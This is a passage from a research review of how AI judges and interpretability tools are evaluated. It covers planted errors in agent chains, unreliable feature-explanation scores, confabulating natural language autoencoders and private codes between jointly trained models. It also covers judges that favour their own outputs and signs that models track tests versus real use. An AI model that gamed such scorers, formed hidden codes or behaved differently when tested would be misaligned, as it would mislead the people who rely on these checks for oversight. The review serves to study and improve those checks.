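Replacing the photograph with text changed people's ratings by no more than about 6 points but raised GPT-4o's by roughly 30. In the text condition, GPT-4o gave 79 points to a description with the wrong clothing colour, about twice as many as people did. A pass mark set for direct scoring would be far too low when the same model compares texts.

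People also considered colour errors much worse than age errors, but GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, which took only text, did not. The fourth model, Doubao, ranked the errors in almost the same order as people did, but with smaller gaps between them. A scorer that treats colour errors as minor will favour image generators that often get colours wrong.

GPT-4o's ranking was no worse when it worked from text instead of the photograph. Its text-based ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the ratings of people who saw the photograph, compared with 0.51 for its photograph-based ratings. The Pearson correlation was about 0.60 for both. However, the text condition supplied a correct description written by a person, which a pipeline does not have. The human ranking may also depend on the method, because the 2020 study that this one extends found colour errors the most serious of the four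 types, ahead of gender errors.

### Scores for text unrelated to the signal

Evaluators also need to know what score a description gets when it contains no information about the output. One example comes from research on systems that use brain recordings to recover the words a person is hearing. Researchers often score the resulting text with embeddings.

In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored fixed phrases unrelated to the recordings. They used BERT-F1, which uses embeddings to match each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, then combines the results into a single score. The phrase "the the" scored 0.868 and "I don't know" scored 0.800, although both had word error rates above 95 percent. A separate study had reported about 0.84 for text decoded from real recordings. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used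 the same sentences, but a score of 0.84 is not evidence of successful decoding by itself.

Zhang and colleagues ran another baseline that replaced the brain recordings with random noise. Their model ranked candidates for the next piece of text, and its first choice was right 90.6 percent of the time with real recordings. With noise of the same duration, it was still right 66.3 percent of the time, because a recording's length helped identify the sentence. When they cut all inputs to the same length, accuracy fell to 5.1 percent with real recordings and 1.5 percent with noise. The brain signal did contribute, but far less than the first result suggested.

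Every describe-then-score pipeline needs a baseline of this kind because an uninformative description rarely gets the lowest score on the scale. In Cao's data, most embedding models gave cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs of sentences that people considered almost entirely dissimilar, and one family of models gave them at least 0.6. A pipeline that scores captions this way and averages 0.75 might therefore be excellent or useless, depending on the embedding model.

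Two baselines are easy to run. The first gives every output the same generic description, such as "a photo of some objects on a table". The second pairs each output with another output's description, which keeps the usual style and length but removes the connection to the output. If the real descriptions score only slightly higher than these baselines, the pipeline is mostly measuring fluency, topic or length. Studies of models that explain neurons use a related control, a rule that assigns scores without using the explanation.

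### Planted figures in longer chains

When several models rewrite a text in turn, an error can become harder to detect. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four language model agents for financial analysis. The first extracts figures from company reports, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a narrative, and the fourth reviews it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures after the first stage, usually by changing an amount by 15 to 40 percent, and looked for them in the text at each stage.

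| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o without the source | Found by a program with the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

A wrong cost figure can turn into a wrong growth rate and then into a sentence about supply problems, which is harder to check than the original number. Most of the decline happened before the final review, as the middle agents transformed the figures.

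The fall from 72.0 to 50.9 percent probably overstates how much detection worsened, because some false figures dropped out of the text and could no longer be found. In a second experiment with a different model, only about 61 percent of the planted figures remained in the final reports when no one intervened. Singh and Pawar also report no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, so how well it distinguishes false claims from true ones is unknown. Part of the decline could be due to GPT-4o flagging fewer claims of any kind in polished prose.

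The second experiment also tested when to check for errors. In one setup, a program compared figures with the correct values after every stage and told the next agent about any errors. This reduced the share of false figures in the final report to 16.2 percent, compared with 58.4 percent with a check only at the end. The comparison overstates the importance of timing, because the final check could detect errors but could not correct them. The result still supports checking a description before another model uses it.

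A judge that read only the finished reports, without the sources, did not rate the more accurate ones higher. With checks at every stage, 68.6 percent of reports were free of planted errors, and the average quality rating was 3.93 out of 5. With a final check, only 20.0 percent were free of planted errors, but the average rating was 4.44. The difference in ratings may be partly noise, since reports with no checks at all averaged 4.16.

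Correct formatting is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) gave a three-stage pipeline evidence from 60 consumer complaints, either intact or with details removed, missing or contradictory. The pipeline made a decision, audited it, and tried to recover from any problem. Damaged evidence did not make the output less well formed. At the decision stage, the share of outputs with valid formatting rose from 51 percent with intact evidence to 85 percent with heavily compressed evidence. Meanwhile, Rahman's measure of success fell from 51 percent to zero.

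That fall does not show that the decisions got worse, because nobody checked them independently. An output counted as successful only if its formatting was valid and the model had marked its own judgement as valid, so a model that correctly reported inadequate evidence would count as failing. The audit stage flagged a problem in all 141 of its valid outputs on damaged evidence.

Both chains produce analyses and decisions, not evaluation scores, so they are only indirect evidence about describe-then-score pipelines. An error also has fewer chances to change form in a single caption followed by a verdict than in four rounds of rewriting. The closest parallel is a pipeline with intermediate steps, such as one that merges captions of 12 views before scoring them. Planting the same false detail before and after the merge would show whether merging hides it.

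## Audits of models that explain other models' internals

Descriptions of a neural network's internal activity cannot be checked directly, as a caption can be checked against its picture. Researchers therefore audit them indirectly by repeating the evaluation with different settings, trying to get the same score without the description, or comparing the description with the text that the network was processing.

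### How feature explanations get their scores

OpenAI's study of GPT-2 explained single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most later work uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features, of which usually fewer than 1 percent are active on a given input. One feature might respond to mathematical terms such as "integral" and "algebra", and another to misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

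The describer, usually called the explainer, writes a short explanation of each feature, as in the GPT-2 study. The scorer then uses the explanation in one of several tests. In simulation, the correlation test from that study, the scorer predicts the feature's activity on each token (a word or part of a word). In detection, it sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A fourth test measures purity, which is high if the passages with the strongest activity are the ones in which the scorer finds the described concept.

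### Changing the settings of the evaluation

Researchers use these scores to compare designs of sparse autoencoder. The comparison works only if the scores depend more on the design than on incidental choices in the evaluation. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied one choice at a time:

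- the corpus, or collection of text (four corpora)
- the random draw of ten example passages from a feature's 100 strongest (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. In a further experiment, they kept these choices fixed and compared three autoencoder designs.

The four evaluation choices together accounted for at least 85 percent of the variance in scores, for every metric and both models. The autoencoder design accounted for 15 percent of the variance in detection scores on Apertus and for 3 percent or less everywhere else. These percentages come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives somewhat different ones, but they lead to the same conclusion.

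These shares make the problem look worse than it is for some comparisons. A researcher who compares two designs averages over hundreds of features, which cancels noise that differs from feature to feature but not a shift that affects all features at once. Such shifts did occur. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw of examples and −0.12 in another. The largest difference between two designs on that model was less than half a standard deviation, and it nearly vanished when the metric was fuzzing.

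With over 200 features in each draw, chance alone should move the average by only a few hundredths, so for a shift that large, something common to all features must have changed between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect the passages used for scoring. The prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per text, although the paper defines simulation token by token. This may also have contributed, because a correlation over a few texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

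#### Reliability of individual scores

To measure whether each feature keeps its score, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much features differ from each other, and the second how much one feature's score changes when the setting changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score. An ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By the usual convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. The table gives the results for Pythia.

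| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording an explanation did little to reduce reliability except in fuzzing, but changing the corpus or the example passages made every metric unreliable. Results on Apertus were similar, although detection was more reliable there when the corpus changed (0.41). Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so the figures for wording may be too favourable.

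The ICC for fuzzing may also be low because nearly all features scored close to chance. Average fuzzing scores on Pythia were only about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. When scores barely differ between features, the ICC is low even if the scorer is consistent.

The average score can stay stable even when the scores of individual features change. If feature A scores 0.9 and feature B scores 0.5, and they swap scores in a second run, the average is 0.7 both times but the ranking has reversed. Detection on Pythia shows the same pattern. Its average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, while the ICC was 0.18. This matters to a researcher who picks the ten best-explained features to study closely or to steer a model. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random selections would.

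Comparing the explanations does not reveal the instability in the scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly identical explanations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanations barely changed, the variation must come from the scoring.

van der Ben and colleagues warn that differences between corpora can be real. A feature that responds to program code may deserve a high score on a corpus of code and a low one on Wikipedia. That can't fully explain the results, because reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. Small samples may be part of the explanation. Each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and only 143 of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile had ten activating examples there.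 An explainer that sees two or three examples can easily settle on the wrong pattern, so a larger corpus might produce steadier scores.

### Earning the score without the explanation

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. If every version of an evaluation gives away the answers in the same way, varying the settings will not expose the leak. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such leaks in public evaluation data by scoring the data with simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the meaning of the text.

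The clearest leak is in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their explanations. A typical test on GPT-2 contains 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't, all with some tokens marked. In an activating passage, the software marks the tokens whose activity is at least 30 percent of the passage's peak. In a non-activating passage, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activity in the activating passages, rounded up. Weakly active tokens count towards that average but aren't marked in the activating passages, so the non-activating passages usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

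A rule can therefore ignore the text and answer "activating" unless a passage has exactly *n* marks. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored the tests. In one test, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so counting marks classified all 25 passages correctly.

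The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it *n*, which the software computes from the activity that the scorer is supposed to predict. A second rule uses only the marks and answers "activating" for any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in its test. On 500 new features, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests from a Gemma model, its lead was too uncertain to show that it was better. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a published version of the software. That version also reproduced the stored order of the passages in every test, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

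Simulation data can leak answers too. In Neuronpedia's GPT-2 examples, 91 percent of activating passages peak on the middle token, because the software cuts each passage around the peak. A rule that predicts activity on the middle token and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activity. In OpenAI's data from 2023, the five passages with the strongest activity come first in each file. Predicting activity throughout those five gave a correlation of 0.23, while GPT-4's simulation reached 0.16. GPT-4 did not see the file order, so it could not have used this cue, but the comparison shows how low a correlation of 0.16 is on that data.

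#### Whether scorers use the leak

A scorer may not use a leak that is available to it. When Chen gave both groups of passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to 0.499, chance level. Llama-3.1-70B's score, one of the original scorers' results, changed by only 0.001, so the model had evidently been judging the words. The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, can no longer be tested this way. In its stored verdicts, it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, so it may have been using position. Passages with an off-centre peak may also be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same passages fell by only about 4 points.

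The data do not show that published rankings are wrong. Chen compared rankings of 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut at random positions, with Jev, a commercial decision model, as the scorer. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and a preplanned test did not find that the leak had reordered the features. That test was not very sensitive. Planting a position cue in half of the features raised their scores without changing the ranking much, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. Nobody knows whether it would detect a real reordering. Chen also removed the cue and rescored one published comparison between a larger and a smaller autoencoder for the same model. The gap changed by 0.004, compared with a published difference of 0.03.

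Absolute scores are less trustworthy than the ranking. Jev's average simulation score was 0.48 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.33 on the randomly cut ones. A controlled comparison showed that the gap came mainly from length. Neuronpedia's passages had 17 tokens each, while the randomly cut ones had 64. Two papers that cut their passages to different lengths can therefore report different scores for equally good explanations.

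Chen proposes reporting each score beside the best score that any rule can achieve on the same items without using the explanation. A score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats that rule with the real explanation and fails to beat it with a shuffled one, taken from another feature. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition because they reach 0.838, while the rule reaches 0.969. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the rule based on the middle token scored 0.003. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Both scorers were clearly using the explanations on these passages, although even the larger correlation is modest.

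### Finding out which part failed

A better explainer can't raise the score of a feature that has no correct short explanation. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive system that helps people tell faults in the explanation from faults in the feature. It shows each feature's activating passages next to explanations from three models and three automatic scores. The user then assigns one of five categories:

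| Category | What went wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | None |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no common pattern | Feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Feature |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a pattern in form, such as a shared prefix | Explainer |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |

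Incoherent splitting is easy to miss when a person looks at one feature at a time. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded only to "state". Each explanation matched its own feature well, and only a comparison of the two showed that the first feature arbitrarily excluded "state".

Three researchers used the system on all 16,384 features. Each spent about two hours labelling some of them by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. By these labels, 45 to 51 percent of the features were well explained, 43 to 46 percent were noisy, and only 5 to 9 percent were failures of the explainer. If this is right, improving the explainer would fix few of the failures, and developers should work on the autoencoder instead.

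Automatic scores were poor at finding noisy features. Kim and colleagues tested a version of the procedure that replaced human judgment with score thresholds. In a set of 233 checked examples, this version identified 10 percent of the noisy features and labeled 58 percent of them well explained. Individual researchers identified 67 to 87 percent of them.

The exact shares are uncertain, however. Kim and colleagues scored the labels with macro-F1, an average over the five categories that weights rare and common ones equally and is 1 for perfect labels. The three researchers' combined labels scored 0.62. Each researcher's handmade labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29, and the classifier labelled almost all of the 16,384 features. One of the paper's authors produced the reference labels with a language model, so they are not independent ground truth. The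 finding that noise is the main problem is better supported, because it also appears in the handmade labels. All three researchers found at least twice as many noisy features as explainer failures, although the system had steered them towards ambiguous cases.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't use a dictionary of features. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes a whole activation in text, and another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text. Unlike in the other pipelines, the two models train together. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor succeeds, so the verbalizer learns to produce descriptions that score well with that reconstructor.

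*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how a natural language autoencoder is trained. The verbalizer receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and it writes a few short fragments of English. The reconstructor reads these and outputs a list of numbers. The reward depends only on how close those numbers are to the original activation, so the text doesn't have to be true, or even readable.

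Two other parts of the training keep the text in fluent, readable English, though it can still be false. Before the joint training, both models learn from activations paired with summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text. During the joint training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned from those summaries.

#### Better reconstruction, more false claims

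Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to make the descriptions more accurate, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims did not decrease. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the descriptions became less accurate as reconstruction improved.

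The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran three checks on the descriptions. In one, it used only the description to answer questions about the original text or the behaviour of the model being explained. In another, it split the description into single claims and compared each with the text the explained model had been processing. In the third, it counted writing defects such as repetition and self-contradiction.

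Lek and colleagues built a confabulation index from the share of claims that the text did not support and the number of writing defects, each relative to its value at the start of joint training. The index correlated with reconstruction quality during training, with coefficients of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes false claims. Most of the problem also predated joint training, during which the share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points and ended near 80 percent.

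The four systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released produced descriptions in which 76.3 to 92.6 percent of the claims were either absent from the source text or contradicted by it. The judge could still use the descriptions alone to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6 percent of the time.

One example suggests how both can be true. In the source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the sentence gives someone's real name, but it offers three wrong names. A reader could easily use this description to pick the right continuation and still be misinformed about the name. Two of the invented surnames, Gellell and Ellzell, resemble the real one, so they may have helped the reconstructor.

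Lek and colleagues also tested for finer distinctions, such as who lent a book to whom. The judge answered a two-way question about a text, first without a description and then with one. Training raised the typical probability it gave the correct answer from 60–67 percent to 68–82 percent, depending on the model. The descriptions therefore became more specific, even as they included more false claims.

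#### Four directions

The reward also has a blind spot, which Lek and colleagues illustrate with an activation of two numbers. The activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The example's reconstructor, like an NLA's, must output a point at distance 1 from the centre, and its penalty is the squared distance between that point and the true activation.

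Suppose the reconstructor has no description and guesses "right". The squared distance is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, for an average of 2. Now suppose a description correctly says that the activation is horizontal, which rules out up and down. Guessing "right" or "left" gives a squared distance of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, and guessing "up" or "down" always gives 2. The true and informative description therefore scores no better than an empty one.

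The general formula for the best achievable penalty is

$$2-2\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert$$

where **μ** is the average of the activations that are compatible with the description. All four directions average to the centre, and so do left and right, so **μ** has length 0 in both cases. The reward registers a detail only if it changes the length of this average.

Lek and colleagues change the task so that such details count. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to "up" as to "right". If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction, the probability is about 51 percent for "right" and 44 percent for "up". Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with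 a squared error of 0.44. If the description is "horizontal", that rules out "up" and raises the probability of "right" to about 96 percent. The best estimate moves to (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.008.

The reward sums this kind of improvement over many noise levels. In the example, the total gain from the word "horizontal" is about one bit, which is the information needed to cut four equally likely options to two.

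#### Results of Flow-NLA

The table compares the released systems with Lek and colleagues' own versions, which they trained with either the standard method or Flow-NLA. "Properties" is the judge's accuracy on 12 tasks about features of the source text, such as its topic or tense.

| Model | Training | Properties correct | Continuation correct | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
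| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% |
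| Gemma-3-27B | Released | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Released | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Flow-NLA lowered the share of bad claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points compared with the standard method, with little loss of usefulness, but most claims were still unsupported. The four-direction example shows how the new reward can register more information, but not why the text should become more truthful. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can still favour unsupported wording. They also note that some technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward, and an automated judge made all the assessments.

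Support in the source text is also different from faithfulness to the model's computation. A description might correctly report that a passage mentions Paris, although the model doesn't use that fact in its next step. It might also be right that the model is processing a question as a trick when nothing in the passage indicates this. The judge left out claims about hidden reasoning, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to check, because they can't be checked against the source text.

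### Swapping the reconstructor

Another risk of joint training is that the verbalizer and reconstructor can develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "sailor" when a story is about a baker. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, so it learns to turn "sailor" back into the activation for a baker. The reconstruction is excellent, but the description misinforms a human reader. Models trained separately can also share mistakes, but this kind of code comes from joint training.

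In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested for such codes with small models and artificial stories. Each story filled the slots of a fixed template, so the correct content of every description was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. If it did, the reconstructor was relying on that claim, and reliance on a false claim was evidence of a code. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

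To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. In the affected slots, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still mattered, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. The same swap is possible in any pipeline that trains a describer against a scorer. If the score drops sharply with a new scorer that still responds to true claims, part of the original score came from conventions between the describer and the original scorer.

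A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a different weakness. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, and only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the test often misses them. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific claims as often, the true share would be nearer 8 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. Separate classifiers also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than general topics. The system therefore seems to reconstruct from the gist and add details that have little effect on the score. This fits the example of the performer's invented names and can be explained without a private code.

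Dingeto proposes training the language model itself so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. With this training, the codes disappeared in the artificial stories. On Pythia-160M, a real but small model, an independent classifier could recover the chosen facts reliably, but a newly trained verbalizer stated them correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time. When an adversary edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the edits removed about 87 percent of the score's penalty for lying, but the classifier still separated true claims from lies with an AUC of 0.95.

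### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Even without a private code, reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to pick out the right activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is different from explaining what the activation does. A description can lead the reconstructor to the right activation while giving a wrong account of its role in the model, just as a reader can use a shelf mark to find a library book without learning its plot.

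An explanation of a model's internals can also be checked by intervening on the model. In an Anthropic study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. The check isn't perfect, because the features came from a simplified substitute for the model, but the answer came from the model itself. It is also slow because each prompt takes a lot of human work, which is why researchers want automatic descriptions.

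The argument does not show that NLA descriptions are usually wrong about the model's computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used evidence other than reconstruction. In one case, an NLA description indicated that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions indicated that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

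Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection but dispute how much they explain. The edited description contains the new word, so the model may be reacting to it much as it would to an instruction in the prompt. Their objection is strongest for the claim that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more or less realistic and found that the descriptions changed as expected. Some internal state therefore tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it might represent artificial wording or the typical format of a benchmark, either of which would respond to the same changes. To test this, a researcher could put a real user's request into benchmark format and see whether the description mentions a test.

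## Measurements of errors that models share

A describer and a scorer that train together can develop a private code, but models that different companies trained separately can also make the same mistakes. This can happen in three ways. The generator and the describer may have the same weakness, as when the generator draws a dog with five legs and the describer overlooks the extra leg. The describer and the scorer may share an expectation, so that a mistake in the description looks plausible to the scorer. Several scorers that read the same description may also misjudge it in the same way, in which case a majority vote repeats the mistake.

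Most available measurements concern judges working in parallel, or a judge and the model it grades, and many use only text.

### Judges that make the graded model's mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so shared training may not explain all of the agreement above chance.

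Whatever the cause, such agreement distorts scores when one model's answers are used as the key for grading another. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct, which is 4 too many. If the weaker model grades the stronger one instead, they still agree on 64 answers, so the stronger model scores 64 percent instead of 80. The error in the score equals the number of shared wrong answers minus the number of the graded model's correct answers that the judge marks wrong.

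The HELM data follow this pattern. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A developer who grades a new model with an older one may therefore miss much of the improvement.

On HELM, model accuracy predicted shared mistakes more strongly than a common provider did. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with about 2 points for a common provider. Common ancestry can matter far more in particular cases. A Llama model that accepts images and a text-only Llama model from the same line gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. These were text questions, but the example is relevant to pipelines that pair a captioner with a text-only scorer, because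 the two can easily descend from the same language model.

This experiment measured a judge and the model it grades, with no description between them. In a describe-then-score pipeline, the closest equivalent pair is the generator and the describer, because only the describer examines the output.

### Leniency towards captions from the same family

Two studies come closer to a describe-then-score pipeline because they have models grade captions. In both, however, the judge also receives the original image or video, which the pipeline's scorer does not.

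In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, both with and without human-written reference captions. A model might score its own captions highly because they are good, or because it scores everything highly. To remove both effects, Koyama and colleagues averaged the scores for each combination of captioner and judge, then standardised the averages, first for each judge and then for each captioner. A positive result means that a judge scored a captioner higher than the other judges did, after adjusting for how strictly each judge scores overall.

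All 12 models gave their own captions higher scores. The highest standardised value was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B, and the maximum possible for one value among 12 is about 3.3. Standardising removes the original units, so a high value can correspond to a small difference in points. In one example that gives the original units, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69.

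LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other members of the LLaVA family, which Koyama and colleagues attribute to reused components and overlapping training data. They suspect that a judge favours text it would have been likely to write itself. That would be a preference for a style rather than a shared mistake about the picture, but the experiment can't distinguish the two because it included no human ratings of the captions.

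*PRIMEAPE* (2026) adds the missing comparison with human preferences, though for text responses. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's response than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. For most pairs of related models, the related judge's excess was larger.

#### Video captions that people rejected

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal et al., 2026) compared judges with people on 196 short video clips. Six models captioned each clip with an overview and a timeline of shorter segments, and trained annotators then accepted or corrected the captions. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the clips and listed the defects in the captions from five of the models, including itself. It found an average of 1.19 defects per caption in its own captions and 1.64 to 2.48 in those of the other four models. Kimi K3, which judged 130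 captions as a cross-check, found an average of 0.48 in its own and 0.74 in the rest.

Gemini scored its own captions as having the fewest defects, but people rejected 41.5 percent of its overviews, compared with 27.5 to 32.1 percent for the other four models that Gemini judged.

Length may explain part of the low count. Gemini wrote the shortest captions, and a shorter caption contains fewer claims that could be false. But annotators found important omissions in more of Gemini's captions than in any other model's. A model that overlooked an event while describing a clip could easily overlook it again while judging, although Khedia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

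Gemini's defect counts barely separated accepted captions from rejected ones, with an AUC of 0.558 (95 percent interval 0.519 to 0.597). The comparison somewhat disadvantages Gemini because it counted defects in both the overview and the timeline, while the human verdict concerned only the overview. About a third of the accepted overviews came with at least one faulty timeline segment. Even so, an evaluator could not have used these counts to decide which captions to trust.

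### How many votes a panel is worth

A common remedy for the bias of one judge is a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how much a panel gains when its members tend to err on the same items. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

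$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.18 votes. More judges would add little, because the result never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been wrong together.

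Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the items. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and 1.99 votes on a separate task with fixed correct answers.

The result comes from a panel of text-only scorers working in parallel, so applying it to a chain, where one model scores another's description, is an inference. The formula describes averaging votes, which a describer and a scorer don't do. The error correlation of 0.391 can't be used in the product rule for chains either, because that rule depends on whether the scorer treats wrong descriptions differently from right ones. The warning that models from different companies often fail on the same items still applies to chains.

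Several scorers that read the same caption are probably worth even fewer independent votes than the formula suggests, because they also lack the same information when the caption leaves something out.

### Agreement with each other but not with people

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, found a case where high agreement among judges was not evidence of accuracy. Three people and three vision-language models compared 60 pairs of generated images. For each pair, they chose the image that more strongly expressed a given cultural value, such as respect for hierarchy, or answered that the two were about the same.

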